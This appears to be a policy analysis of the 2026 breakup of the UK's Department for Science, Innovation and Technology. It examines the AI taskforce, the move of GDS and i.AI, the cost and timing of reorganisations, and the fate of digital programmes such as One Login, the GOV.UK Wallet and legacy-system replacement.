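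Sonia Patel, the interim chief technology officer, told a techUK conference in June that AI would fail if government "simply layered" it onto fragmented systems, inconsistent data and ageing infrastructure. She said weak foundations had already stalled or stopped innovation in many parts of the public sector. Transport has to run and pay for its own systems, while Patel's post, which covers common standards and designs, is also in GDS.

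Transport must make sure that Consult will not expose the replies or give attackers a way into the department's network. The Government Cyber Unit is in DCMS but outside GDS, and the AI Security Institute is on the prime minister's side of government. Even if the institute has tested the model Consult runs on, a good result would not show that Transport's consultation data was safe.

Transport would not need to buy Consult, although someone has to pay for the computing. If it preferred a private company's tool, it could buy one through the AI Dynamic Purchasing System, which the Government Commercial Agency oversees from the Cabinet Office. In May 2026 Emran Mian told the Public Accounts Committee that the system gave access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote. GDS's commercial team at DCMS could try to negotiate a shared deal.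 An unusual project might need the Treasury's approval.

Finally, Transport's officials check the themes that Consult has found, and its ministers answer for what they decide about the driving test.

In June 2026 DSIT was responsible for the central work at every step except procurement and Treasury approval. DCMS now has most of that work, so the people responsible for data, technology and government cyber security are still in the same department as the people building the tool. BIST does not need to be involved. For a tool like Consult, the three-way split that critics complained about therefore creates one new gap, between the team that decides which tools matter and the teams that make them work. The taskforce is also now in the same part of government as the Government Commercial Agency, which may help when a department wants to buy its AI from a company.

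A tool for councils involves more organisations. In *How to build an AI team in government* (2026), Shahrukh Wani, an admirer of the team who co-wrote a playbook on the lessons of i.AI, predicts that one of i.AI's applications could cut the time for most planning decisions from eight weeks to four. To achieve this, i.AI would have to persuade individual councils, each with its own systems and suppliers, to use it. Councils also get guidance on cyber security from the housing ministry, which is separate from both the Cabinet Office and DCMS, according to the government's *Quarterly report January March 2026* (2026).

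### What leadership from the centre can add

The Cabinet Office based its case for the taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines. It argued that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could achieve extraordinary results. The argument has some merit, because a permanent secretary who ignores advice from GDS may hesitate to ignore a team working for Burnham. A central team can also back a few tools where departments would otherwise run dozens of separate trials.

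But the Vaccine Taskforce had a small number of products to obtain and could easily tell whether it had them. Spreading AI means persuading hundreds of organisations to change how they work, with no obvious point at which the job is finished.

The taskforce's accountability is also not especially clear. Narayan leads the taskforce, which reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary. Patrick Vallance, as chair, reports directly to Burnham, and the taskforce is based with Louise Haigh. On 10 August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported the appointment of Ollie Ilott, who presumably runs the taskforce from day to day while Narayan leads it politically.

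Ilott is a good choice. His previous official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, shows that he had run DSIT's AI group since August 2025, was a founding director of the AI Security Institute, and had worked in Number 10 and on the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce. His appointment partly answers Lord Tarassenko's worry about a 12-month delay because he already knew the work, but his new team still had to agree its role with GDS.

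On 22 July, ministers promised that the prime minister would have an AI adviser. The announcement of Vallance's appointment two days later did not mention the post, and no one appears to have been appointed to it since. Vallance may be doing the job in practice, since he has direct access to Burnham.

The AI Security Institute has moved and also gained funding. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for it to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. Better tests should help departments choose safer models, but the money does not address the old systems and poor data that Patel described.

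The early history of i.AI is the closest thing to a trial of running AI tools from the centre of government. Laura Gilbert, who founded it in late 2023, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in March 2025 that it was formally part of the Cabinet Office but reported to Number 10. Senior people, especially politicians, were excited by it. Many junior civil servants wanted to learn, and Redbox, the government's internal alternative to ChatGPT, began at one of the events where they worked with engineers. But some officials saw the team as a threat, and Gilbert described "a lot of natural pushback" from departments against a central team trying to change how they worked.

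Her account suggests that being close to the prime minister gets a team attention and recruits but not necessarily cooperation. When the committee discussed whether DSIT was the right place for GDS, she said that with the right backing "it does not matter where it sits". She estimated that only about 100 of DSIT's 2,200 staff claimed any technical skill before GDS arrived, so GDS has already worked in a mostly non-technical department. She had recommended running the digital centre as a somewhat separate enterprise within DSIT, and Susannah Storey could run it that way at DCMS.

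### An AI minister without the engineers

Sohi gave the best argument for keeping AI and digital services together, though he was speaking weeks before the breakup and not about it. He told the techUK conference that there was "a bit of a chasm" between the government's ambition for AI and its progress. Small teams solved small problems well but had no way to spread what they had made. He said the organisations that did best treated AI as an extension of how they already built and ran services.

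If Sohi is right, departments will struggle to adopt AI through a separate programme, because they need the same designers, engineers and testing methods for AI as for any other digital service. Sohi worked for GDS, so he had reason to emphasise its methods. But he also criticised central control, and his criticism applies to the taskforce as much as to GDS. GDS was under pressure to update its February 2025 AI guidance, much of which was already out of date, and he thought a new version would soon be wrong too. He preferred central guidance based on what departments such as the Home Office had found to work.

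Christine Bellamy, who runs GDS's products, told the same audience that AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a person, probably had the most potential for public services. She imagined GOV.UK recognising a user and connecting them to other agents, or to their bank, with the user staying in control. Such a service would need secure sign-in, reliable information and public trust. GDS already works on all three, while the taskforce would have to start almost from nothing.

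Until July, Liz Kendall's digital roadmap covered this work in a single plan. Published in January 2026, it made commitments in six areas, including AI, infrastructure and services (Trendall, 2026, *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?*). It is unclear whether the taskforce or GDS is now responsible for the AI commitments.

DSIT had not fully joined AI and digital government either. Ilott's group dealt with AI opportunities and the AI Security Institute, while Middleton's dealt with AI in public services. Each had its own director general, but both answered to Mian and, above him, to Kendall. Now Romeo may be able to settle a disagreement between Ilott and Middleton, but one between Narayan and Lisa Nandy could reach Burnham.

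Ministers have also begun to bring AI into public services without relying on GDS. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced four competitions on 31 August, with Narayan's support. In one, companies will work with the health department on systems that automate tasks and coordinate care in the NHS. Others involve BIST, ARIA, the Ministry of Defence and the National Cyber Security Centre, but GDS is not a named partner in any of the four.

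That can be justified for defence or research computing, where GDS has little to offer. The NHS competition is more worrying, because hospitals buy their own technology and a system that works in one may not work in the next. The health department has technologists who can deal with this, but they will face the problem Sohi described. Sohi leads the government's work on solving that problem from another department.

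Burnham could give the taskforce engineers by moving i.AI back to the Cabinet Office, where Narayan and Ilott would control the team. But this would be i.AI's third change of department since 2024, and it would separate the team from the data, technology and cyber security officials whose help Consult needs. Creating a second i.AI instead would also be hard. Gilbert's applicants had to pass a four-hour coding test, and she thought the usual civil service interviews were unsuited to hiring technologists.

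A written agreement between the Cabinet Office and DCMS would cost much less. Narayan could choose the tools that matter most, i.AI could build them under Storey's management, and the two departments could make one official accountable for each tool. Consult would be a good first choice because its full launch is due in 2027.

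## What the reorganisation costs in time, money and staff

Burnham's ministers have not said what closing DSIT will cost. *Machinery of Government changes* gives no cost, staff numbers or timetable. A week after the announcement, Redwood, who had welcomed the closure, asked what the transfer plan was, how much it would cost and who would control it. Nobody in government has publicly answered him.

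Outside government, Dunlop warned that reorganisations can cost "hundreds of millions of pounds", and Lord Tarassenko told peers that this one would take 12 months. Dunlop's figure is probably several times too high for DSIT. Tarassenko's forecast looks about right for moving staff to a new payroll, but too short for moving their computer systems.

### What moving a team involves

Reporting lines are the easiest part of a move if the government keeps teams whole. For an engineer who works on One Login, the responsible minister changed from Liz Kendall to Lisa Nandy in July 2026, but the manager and tasks stayed the same. Alex Chisholm, then chief operating officer of the civil service, told Markson that officials had limited the disruption in 2023 by moving everyone under a director general together in most cases, so most people kept their managers and computer systems. GDS moved to DCMS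 in the same way, with both of its groups intact. DSIT's finance and personnel staff are harder to place, because they served teams that have gone to three different departments.

DSIT goes on employing and paying the engineer until the government legally transfers her to DCMS. Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, but its first staff, about 935 from the business department and 800 from the culture department, were not due to transfer until mid-June, according to *DSIT made up of 800 DCMS staffers and 935 from BEIS* (Trendall, 2023). Building Digital UK came under DSIT at the same time without its staff changing employer, so some bodies can skip this step.

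Aligning pay in a merged department can take years. Departments set their own pay below the most senior grades, so two people doing the same job after a merger may earn different amounts. Gordon Brown created a universities department in 2007 and closed it two years later, before officials had finished aligning its staff's pay and conditions. Dave Penman, leader of the FDA union for senior civil servants, told Dunton (2025) that this left problems that "took years to resolve", partly because the Treasury would not provide extra money. GDS staff, who had legally belonged to DSIT for only 14 months when Burnham moved them again, could end up in a similar position.

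The engineer will also need new IT accounts and probably a new laptop. The business department had to do this work after Sunak's reorganisation, when almost 2,000 of its staff were still using its predecessor's systems. *DBT's Machinery of Government* (Saxby and Alegieuno, 2025) describes how the department moved them in four stages: email and personal files, shared document sites, applications, and finally laptops and phones. Officials reviewed 735 document sites to check whether each belonged to them, to the energy department or to DSIT. Their supplier's contract ended partway through, and work stopped while they brought in a new one. Two years after the reorganisation, they were still "nearing the end".

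The managers called this one of the fastest and most cost-efficient migrations of its size in government. They were judging their own work and gave no cost figure. If they are right, other departments should expect to take more than two years.

Dunton reports that DSIT and the energy department shared a corporate service that managed buildings, security and IT for both. DSIT's staff therefore have to leave systems that the energy department still needs. In September DCMS had a team managing these shared services. Some of the science officials joining BIST worked for the business department until 2023, but that department has since changed its IT, so they will probably need new laptops when they rejoin their former colleagues.

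Buildings should cause less trouble, because all the headquarters involved are in or near Whitehall. According to Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records, Kendall and her ministers had rooms at 26 Whitehall. Someone has to decide who gets those rooms. The Business and Trade Committee asked Reynolds in July whether his department would open any new regional offices.

GDS's contracts with suppliers also have to move, and DCMS will need a legal basis to enforce and pay for them. The *Transfer of Functions (Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport)* (2017), which followed the culture department's change of name, dealt with property, rights and liabilities as well as ministers' powers. It came into force on 8 November, about four months after the change. Nandy's second title, as science and technology secretary, should cover the gap until a similar order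 takes effect.

Ministers now also have to divide what is left of DSIT's 2026-27 budget between three departments. DSIT published its spending plans for the year shortly before it closed, and they included £117.2 million more for GDS, according to *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (Horton, 2026). Parliament approves each department's spending through documents called Estimates, and ministers would normally divide the money in the Supplementary Estimates, early in 2027.

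Shared costs are the hardest to divide. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), DSIT spent £209.6 million on corporate administration in 2024-25, including £84.1 million for staff and £28.3 million for Matrix, a programme to combine several departments' corporate services. Matrix may make later reorganisations cheaper if all the departments involved end up on the same systems, but for now it also has to be divided. The Business and Trade Committee also asked what liabilities Reynolds had inherited from DSIT, but he does not appear to have published a reply.

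### From £15 million to "hundreds of millions"

Dunlop's source was *Creating and dismantling government departments*, a 2019 Institute for Government study by Tim Durrant and Gemma Tetlow. They put the direct cost of a new department or a mid-sized merger at around £15 million, mainly for offices, IT, personnel systems and branding. They also estimated the value of lost work by assuming that a fifth of the staff would be a fifth less productive for ten months, which comes to 3.3% of a year's pay bill. By that method, the business and energy department that Theresa May created in 2016 lost £34 million worth of work.

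The Institute for Government describes the £34 million in lost productivity as additional to the £15 million for setting up a department, so the total is £49 million. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, opened by treating £34 million as the whole cost, which left £19 million for lost productivity.

Dunlop's "hundreds of millions" almost certainly refers to Tony Blair's creation of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in 2001. Johnstone puts the total cost at £173 million: £9 million for set-up, £24 million in lost productivity and £140 million to align the salaries of DWP's two predecessors. That would be more than £200 million at today's prices, so the phrase has some basis. But DWP had more than 100,000 staff, and four-fifths of the cost came from aligning pay.

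DSIT was far smaller, with 3,449 full-time equivalent staff in July 2025, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT staff numbers increase by more than half as GDS moves in* (2025). Breaking it up would have to cost £58,000 per full-time equivalent to reach £200 million.

The Institute's own method produces a much lower figure. DSIT's payroll cost £23.2 million in June 2025, or about £278 million a year, so ten months of disruption would cost around £9 million. BIST and DCMS have each taken on enough of DSIT to count as a mid-sized merger. Two such mergers would cost £30 million at 2019 prices, or roughly £40 million now. The total is about £50 million, less than half the extra money GDS was due to receive in 2026-27.

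This estimate could easily be too low. It leaves out the cost of aligning pay and any time lost by people who already worked at BIST and DCMS. If the disruption lasted two years, the cost of lost productivity among DSIT's staff alone would rise to about £22 million. The assumption that a fifth of staff lose a fifth of their productivity is a guess, although the Institute calls it conservative. Even so, the total would probably reach hundreds of millions of pounds only if ministers raised pay across one of the larger departments.

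The 2020 merger of the Foreign Office with the international development department cost at least £24.7 million, according to a National Audit Office figure reported by Dunton. That figure excludes disruption, low morale and a new personnel and finance system, so £15 million for each merger may be an underestimate.

Estimates made during a reorganisation deserve less trust. In 2023 the Liberal Democrats said Sunak's changes would cost £60 million, and the Institute reportedly put the cost at about £100 million. In *What does civil service reorganisation mean for taxpayers?*, Roberts found little evidence for either number and thought both were based on the 2019 figure of £15 million. He runs the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, so he had no reason to play down the cost. His explanation fits the lower number, since Sunak created or remade four departments and four times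 £15 million is £60 million.

There may never be an official figure for what the 2026 reorganisation cost. An Institute for Government study found that Whitehall kept little information on what its reorganisations cost or achieved. According to the institute's later work (2019), the Treasury argues that reorganisations should be cost-neutral and refuses to provide extra money for them. Departments therefore have to use their existing budgets, and officials waste time looking for fairly small sums. If the Treasury refuses again, GDS and the other teams will pay for their own move out of money meant for their work.

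### How long the last move took

In January 2025, six months after ministers announced that GDS would move to DSIT, Peter Kyle told Parliament that the team leading the new digital centre had "now been established", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Yet most of its staff were still Cabinet Office employees. The government did not complete the legal transfer until 13 May 2025, and DSIT's headcount rose from 2,434 in May to 3,368 in June.

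DSIT's spokesperson told Civil Service World that the 38% jump in headcount in one month reflected the transfer of GDS, and the timing fits a legal change in mid-May that reached the payroll a month later. Recruitment explains little of the jump, since headcount had grown by only 211 between July 2024 and May 2025. *DSIT Assumes Responsibility for Government and Public Sector Cyber Security* (Cyber Exchange, 2025) records that GDS also took over government cyber security on 3 June. The cyber team may account for a few of the 934 extra staff, although its people would have had to change payroll unusually quickly.

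DSIT's monthly pay bill also rose, by 70% in the year to June 2025. Most of the increase was pay for staff the Cabinet Office had previously paid, so it was not a cost of reorganising. DSIT's spending on temporary workers rose from £494,000 in June 2024 to £4.17 million in June 2025, but many of them probably came with GDS too.

The table compares this move with others.

| Reorganisation | Stage reached | Time since it began | Source |
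|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of DSIT, 2023 | Legal transfer of staff | 4 months | Trendall |
| GDS to DSIT, 2024 | Minister declares the digital centre established | 6 months | Parallel Parliament |
| GDS to DSIT, 2024 | Legal transfer of staff | 10 months | Civil Service World |
| GDS to DSIT, 2024 | Staff switch to new laptops | 2 years | Laura Gilbert |
| New business department, 2023 | IT migration nearly finished | 2 years | Saxby and Alegieuno |
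| Foreign Office merger, 2020 | Merger complete | More than 2 years | Dunton |

Tarassenko's 12-month forecast, which Computer Weekly reported, is close to the time GDS staff took to reach DSIT's payroll and about half the time they waited for laptops. It is also a little shorter than the average government reorganisation, which *Subjecting Donald Trump's War against the Administrative State to Management Science* puts at over 14 months, compared with 11 in the private sector. The article also found that longer reorganisations were much less successful.

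At the pace of the 2023 reorganisation, DSIT's staff would legally join their new departments by late November 2026. At the pace of the 2024 one, they would join in May 2027, and GDS would get its DCMS laptops in summer 2028. There is more pressure to finish this time because DSIT has to close, whereas in 2024 the Cabinet Office could have kept employing GDS staff indefinitely. But three departments now have to agree on who gets what.

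The best evidence that services suffered is the finding by Onwurah's committee, quoted by Civil Service World, that the 2024 move helped to hold back the digital blueprint. A late payroll transfer does not prove it, because people can do good work while another department pays them. The MPs did not separate the move's effect from that of shifting priorities, so the reorganisation may have caused only part of the delay. The dates do support their finding, since Kyle published the blueprint four months before most of the people who were to carry it out legally joined his department.

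In 2025 the Public Accounts Committee also complained that, after the move, it was "not yet clear who is ultimately responsible" for improving how government buys technology. Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues* reports that the Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence was to have 24 experts, while about 6,000 people, mostly generalists, did commercial work across government.

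### Staff between departments

The breakup affected everyone at DSIT and in the Cabinet Office teams for digital identity and investment security. Some of them waited at least seven weeks to learn where they would work. Even senior appointments were unclear at first. On 4 August BIST still would not confirm who its science minister was, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026), although a Labour Party account on LinkedIn had already named Chris McDonald.

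Prospect (2026), a union that represents civil service specialists, responded on 22 July by asking for detailed consultation on which teams would move and early commitments to protect staff's job security, terms and conditions. It had not yet secured those commitments. In a letter to Louise Haigh about its wider priorities, the union also asked for progress on specialist pay, an old grievance that could get worse if DCMS and DSIT staff compare salaries.

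Ministers do not appear to have announced any job losses from the breakup. But two of the three departments taking on DSIT's staff were already shrinking. Before the breakup, the Institute for Government reported that the Cabinet Office planned to cut 1,200 jobs and the business department 1,500. DSIT officials who move to either may arrive in the middle of another restructuring. Matt Newman, the FDA's officer for the business department, was already criticising its "AI-enabled" restructure. In *Technology cannot replace trust*, he argued that nobody benefits "when change happens by stealth" and wanted the department to work openly with its staff.

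Uncertainty can make people leave even if their jobs are safe. After the Foreign Office merger, annual turnover at Grade 6, a senior management grade just below the senior civil service, almost doubled, from 5.3% in 2019-20 to 10.4% in 2022-23, according to Dunton. That should worry DCMS, because grades 6 and 7 accounted for 804 of the 1,226 staff DSIT gained in the year GDS arrived. Engineers at those grades can find work in the private sector, much as aid specialists could leave for charities. The comparison is limited, though, because many development officials disliked the new department's aims as well as the upheaval, while GDS's work has changed much less.

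The chief operating officer post on the former DSIT side of DCMS is vacant. This is awkward because the holder would oversee that side's finance, personnel and commercial work just when DCMS has to combine it with its own. On its September chart, DCMS marked only one director general as interim, Nicola Hewer, who runs the society, media and culture group.

GDS itself had more continuity. Its two directors general, Christine Bellamy and Emily Middleton, stayed in charge of their groups, and in August GDS told staff and followers on LinkedIn that its "mission remains unchanged", Markson reported. That both stayed is better evidence of continuity than the message, which an organisation would be expected to put out during a reorganisation. Middleton's case is the more surprising, because she was leading her group through a second move as her post approached its original time limit. The government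 created the post for the 2024 move as a temporary one, meant to last no more than two years, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the government's new digital broom sweep the civil service clean*.

DSIT's monthly staffing figures showed when GDS actually changed departments in 2025, and DCMS's figures should do the same for this move. A rise of a thousand or more in a single month would mark the legal transfer. A steady fall in staff at grades 6 and 7 afterwards would be an early sign that GDS was losing the people who know its systems best.

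## What happened to digital services and programmes

GDS's main services have come through the breakup well. GDS still runs GOV.UK, its payment platform and One Login, and in the autumn it improved One Login and the digital wallet. The reforms that depend on other departments are doing worse, but many were already late in June 2026, when DSIT was still in charge.

The reason for the difference is practical. People who run a website can keep running it under a new minister if they stay together, as GDS's teams did. But to agree a shared contract for cloud computing, GDS needs other departments to commit money, and their officials may prefer to wait until they know who is in charge. Civil Service World's *Digital disruption* (2026), published ten days after DSIT was abolished, called the abolition "baffling" from a digital transformation perspective. But anyone blaming the breakup for a delay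 has to check first whether DSIT had already caused it.

### What DSIT had already delayed or dropped

DSIT published its roadmap for digital government in January 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026) describes it as an action plan for the whole public sector, covering the most important products and reforms planned up to 2030. In *The government needs to set out how it will achieve its vision*, Dunlop and Rowland welcomed parts of the roadmap, such as the plan to map the government's technology, but called the whole a "disjointed series of case studies". They pointed out that governments had also promised personalised digital services in 2005 and 2013. They thought changing how civil servants work behind the website was the hard part, because it requires departments to cooperate.

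Within three months, DSIT was changing the plan. Ian Murray wrote to Onwurah's committee on 1 April, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that he had closed four AI tools: Parlex, which searched decades of parliamentary debates; Redbox, an assistant that officials used for policy summaries and briefings; Medguard, which supported pharmacists; and Caddy, a chatbot that helped advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. Murray said that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them and the teams could now work on harder problems in areas such as social housing and education. DSIT kept Consult and also Extract, which digitises old planning documents.

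Closing Redbox was reasonable if civil servants could get a better assistant elsewhere. It also left the government with fewer AI tools of its own before Burnham arrived, so the breakup did not cause that reduction.

The digital sourcing strategy, which was meant to help departments decide when to build technology and when to buy it, is a clearer case of delay. DSIT was due to publish it by the end of March, but Murray paused it until early May. At the start of July officials were still reviewing it, and a spokesperson told Trendall only that a new date would follow soon.

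Two more items had slipped to the summer, according to the UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026). These were leadership arrangements between central and local government, and the first stage of work on the National Digital Exchange, a planned portal where public bodies could find common digital tools. Both came due at about the time Burnham closed the department, so it is hard to say what caused any later delay.

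DSIT had also postponed several commitments it had made to the Public Accounts Committee, which had made recommendations on the use of AI in government. On 18 May 2026 Emran Mian sent the committee new dates, which Beyond the Vote summarises in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

| Promise to the committee | Original date | Date set in May 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
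| Measure what outdated systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Government has promised an action plan by the end of the year |
| Track the money for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Unclear |
| Improve how government buys AI | January 2026 | September 2026 | Unclear |
| Issue guidance on reporting digital and AI performance | June 2026 | December 2026 | Deadline has not passed |
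| Bring digital and procurement skills onto departments' boards | June 2026 | December 2026 | Deadline has not passed |

Mian had planned to publish the method for measuring costs in a Technology Modernisation Action Plan. This is probably the action plan that ministers promised MPs in October. If so, its autumn date may have slipped by a few weeks since the breakup, compared with a delay of most of a year under DSIT.

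Mian gave several reasons for the delays, including the time it took to staff the work on outdated systems and "considerable change" in the government's digital strategy and organisation. Critics of the breakup can use the second reason as evidence that reorganising slows the work. It also weakens the argument that DSIT had settled, since its permanent secretary was still citing organisational change two months before Burnham closed it.

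DSIT said a sixth recommendation, on digital skills, was complete by 11 May, two months after it was due. The committee wrote again on 16 June to ask about progress. Mian replied on 14 July, promising a digital workforce strategy, free technology courses for all civil servants and a framework for cyber skills, all by the third quarter of the financial year 2026-27, which probably means by the end of December. He also wanted digital, data and cyber specialists to grow from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. DCMS took over these commitments a week later.

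### GOV.UK, its app and GOV.UK Pay

GOV.UK carried the announcements about DSIT's closure while the site's own staff were changing departments. The move left minor traces on the site. In late November, for example, the Government Digital Service page still directed freedom of information requests to DSIT, which might delay a request but does not affect services such as car tax.

The GOV.UK app was growing before the breakup. GDS finished a trial of council services in the app in March 2026 and planned to use the results to decide what to add next. It is unclear how many council services GDS has added since. GDS can maintain the app on its own, but adding a council service also depends on the council, whose computer systems may be old or run by a supplier. Murray and GDS would have faced this difficulty in any department.

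GOV.UK Pay, which public bodies use to take payments online, reached its tenth anniversary on 2 September. GDS launched it while part of the Cabinet Office and has kept it running through moves to DSIT and then DCMS. A council that takes parking payments through Pay has little reason to care which minister is in charge of it, and would have to find a replacement if it stopped using Pay.

### One Login and the GOV.UK Wallet

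One Login was growing steadily before the breakup. Murray told MPs in March that 13.2 million people had used it to prove their identity, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). In September GDS put the number of users at more than 23 million. People can sign in to some services without proving who they are, so the two figures probably measure different things and do not show that One Login gained ten million users in six months.

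GDS gave the September figure in an announcement on 14 September, eight weeks after the breakup, that it was introducing passkeys across One Login. A passkey lets people sign in with their face, a fingerprint or the PIN on their device, so there is no password for a fraudster to steal. GDS must have done much of the work while it was in DSIT, so DCMS cannot take much credit. But the announcement shows that changing departments did not stop a security project affecting millions of people.

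The GOV.UK Wallet, which holds official documents on a phone, has made slower progress. Its first document, the digital Veteran Card, launched in October 2025. Veterans had downloaded just over 23,000 by November 2026, a modest number for a card available nationwide. Ministers had originally named the driving licence among the first documents too, and a digital licence would reach far more people.

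On 19 October GDS let registered digital verification companies apply to join the wallet's sandbox, where they can test their software. These companies check people's identity or age for other businesses. The wallet will be much more useful if shops and employers can accept its documents through services they already use.

The breakup may have helped here. DCMS now has both digital identity policy and the team building the wallet, so one secretary of state can settle disagreements over what private companies may do with the wallet. There is no evidence that the change brought the sandbox forward, and GDS may have planned the October date under DSIT. Still, the sandbox is a better sign for private providers than Computer Weekly's editor expected when he suggested they might gain from GDS's identity products losing priority.

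### The end of the digital ID scheme

One Login and the wallet predate Starmer's digital ID scheme, which Burnham scrapped. Starmer first wanted digital ID to be mandatory and part of employers' checks on new staff. Burnham publicly opposed that policy at the time, according to Ball. Starmer later dropped the requirement but still planned to introduce a single digital ID across government services.

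In October 2025 Starmer had moved the policy from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, leaving DSIT to design and build the scheme. The Cabinet Office ran a public consultation in early 2026 and planned a People's Panel, in which a diverse group of the public would discuss the trade-offs. The scheme was therefore still some way from a finished design when it lost political support.

In June 2026 MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee supported the decision to make digital ID voluntary but found its design, cost and scope uncertain. They could not tell whether it was a foundation for the rest of digital government or one project among many. They also warned that digital ID, which ministers had promised by the end of the parliament, would struggle unless the government modernised its systems first.

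In Burnham's first week, Number 10 announced that he was abandoning the digital ID scheme and would put the money towards a tax cut on electricity bills. Darren Jones, who had just left the government, then revealed that nobody had ever costed the scheme. Money may still have been set aside for it, but without a costing, ministers had little basis for saying how much the cancellation would save.

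The breakup then moved the remaining digital identity policy work to DCMS. This work still matters without a national scheme because people have to prove who they are to government and private companies. The decision to cancel the scheme was separate from the breakup.

The end of digital ID should not be blamed on the breakup of DSIT, even though both happened within days of each other. DSIT no longer controlled the policy, so Burnham could have scrapped the scheme and kept the department. He could also have kept the scheme after breaking up DSIT, which would have reunited the policy staff with the people designing the scheme, nine months after Starmer separated them. The reports that appeared before Burnham took office also treated the breakup and the end of digital ID as separate plans.

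The cancellation may still have affected GDS, which lost a project that Starmer had made a personal priority and, with it, a reason for other departments to take notice of it. But its engineers no longer have to build a national ID while extending One Login and the wallet. Which effect is larger depends on how many people were working on digital ID and what they do now, and ministers have not said either.

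### The roadmap after July

In early July, parts of the roadmap were on time and others were late. Trendall found that the government had opened a supplier information service in March and, in April, launched new arrangements for checking digital projects. It had also started a scheme to bring back technical specialists who had been out of work for at least 18 months. The rollout of Extract to councils, due to reach all of them from May, was still "ongoing". DSIT said it was still working on its principles, due that summer, for making services accessible to people who struggle with technology.

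Much of what remained needed agreement between departments. They were due to start sharing annual data on their digital services' performance in August, and secretaries of state were to answer for the results in regular reviews. Several of them had been in their jobs for only a few weeks by then. A digital policy consultant told Ball in July that he did not expect to get any work done before September or October. It is unclear whether the first exchange of data went ahead.

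The breakup may also have disrupted progress reports. The government's first quarterly report on the roadmap covered January to March and promised an initial set of measures in the next one. A week before DSIT closed, Mian repeated the plan to publish them. The second report does not appear to have come out. If it has not, the breakup is a likely reason, because the report would have been due around when the people responsible for it changed departments. But MPs had already complained in June about the lack of overall measures, so they were missing under DSIT too.

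In January 2026, DSIT launched CustomerFirst, a GDS unit that redesigns how public bodies deal with the people who use them. Its job was to transform up to four important services by March 2028. Its staff were to learn from the best private companies and redesign phone calls, messages and casework without being held back by old systems. By spring it had started its first project, with the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), and DSIT expected to announce more partners soon.

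CustomerFirst survived the move to DCMS. It has under 16 months left to meet its target, and it is unclear whether it has found partners beyond DVLA. DVLA belongs to the Department for Transport, so CustomerFirst has always had to work with another department. DCMS can keep employing the unit's designers, but each further project requires another department to let outsiders redesign one of its services.

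### Outdated systems

In April Murray called replacing outdated systems "our most urgent task", according to Global Government Forum. But DSIT could not give a full account when a member of the House of Lords asked how many such systems departments had fixed or closed since January. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records a minister's explanation that in 2025 DSIT suspended the scheme under which departments reported their old systems, because they found it too much of a burden.

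The Public Accounts Committee wanted DSIT to decide within six months which systems to investigate first. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), Mian replied in May that he could not produce a reliable list. The existing data dated from 2024 and left out the NHS, the police and councils. It also measured how severe the problems were, which is a poor guide to where old systems waste the most staff time. These are fair objections, but DSIT had itself suspended the reporting that could have kept the data current.

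On 28 May DSIT also delayed its plan for collecting better data, from June to autumn 2026. The UK government's *Understanding our digital systems* says this was because the team responsible was not fully in place when ministers published the roadmap. DCMS therefore took over a programme that had only recently acquired its staff. Murray is still a minister there, which should help, and the action plan promised for the end of 2026 will show whether the team kept working through the move.

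Departments do most of the work of replacing legacy systems, and the breakup did not move their teams. The UK government's *Upgrading outdated legacy systems* lists several projects. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was due to move every Severe Disablement Allowance case to a rebuilt service by December 2026, and to use the new code as a model for other benefits. The environment department, DEFRA, planned to move 19 critical applications to the cloud. The Home Office has been replacing the Police National Computer. If DWP misses its date, the difficulty of moving benefit payments is a more likely cause than anything that happened at DSIT.

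The best example of central help was a trial of AI tools that repair old code. DSIT first tried them with DEFRA, whose team completed nine months of work in four weeks. DEFRA then carried on independently with its own programme, while DSIT extended the trial to four other organisations. This kind of help holds up well in a reorganisation because a department that has learned to use the tools no longer depends on the team that introduced them.

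Departments find it harder to agree on which systems should come first. DWP will naturally put benefits ahead of a database whose problems mainly affect the Home Office. Mian planned to gather each department's priorities through the twice-yearly Digital Business Reviews rather than impose a central list. Storey can continue that approach from DCMS, but it will produce a national order of priorities only if someone is willing to overrule a department.

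### Government cyber security

DSIT presented its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) to Parliament in January. GOV.UK now labels the plan as dating from the Starmer government, but this does not cancel it. The staff responsible for carrying it out moved to DCMS.

The government's service for finding security weaknesses in public sector websites was already working well before the breakup. It alerts the organisations responsible, and by spring 2026 they were fixing serious weaknesses in just over a week on average, down from nearly two months. Staff can keep looking for weaknesses under any minister, but the organisation affected, such as a council or hospital, still has to fix them.

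In July, the month DSIT closed, GDS was due to issue stronger standards for recording digital equipment and systems. In September it was to introduce automated tools for GovAssure, the scheme for independently checking the government's most critical systems. By December it was to have a basis for improving security among suppliers, since attackers can reach a department through a company that works for it. It is unclear whether GDS met the July and September dates.

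How DCMS organises this work could matter more than the change of department. DSIT gave all three tasks to GDS, but the September chart puts the Government Cyber Unit in Connolly's group, outside GDS. Much of the weakness lies in old technology, which Middleton's side deals with. Storey oversees both and can make them work together, so the problem should be easier to solve than one between two departments.

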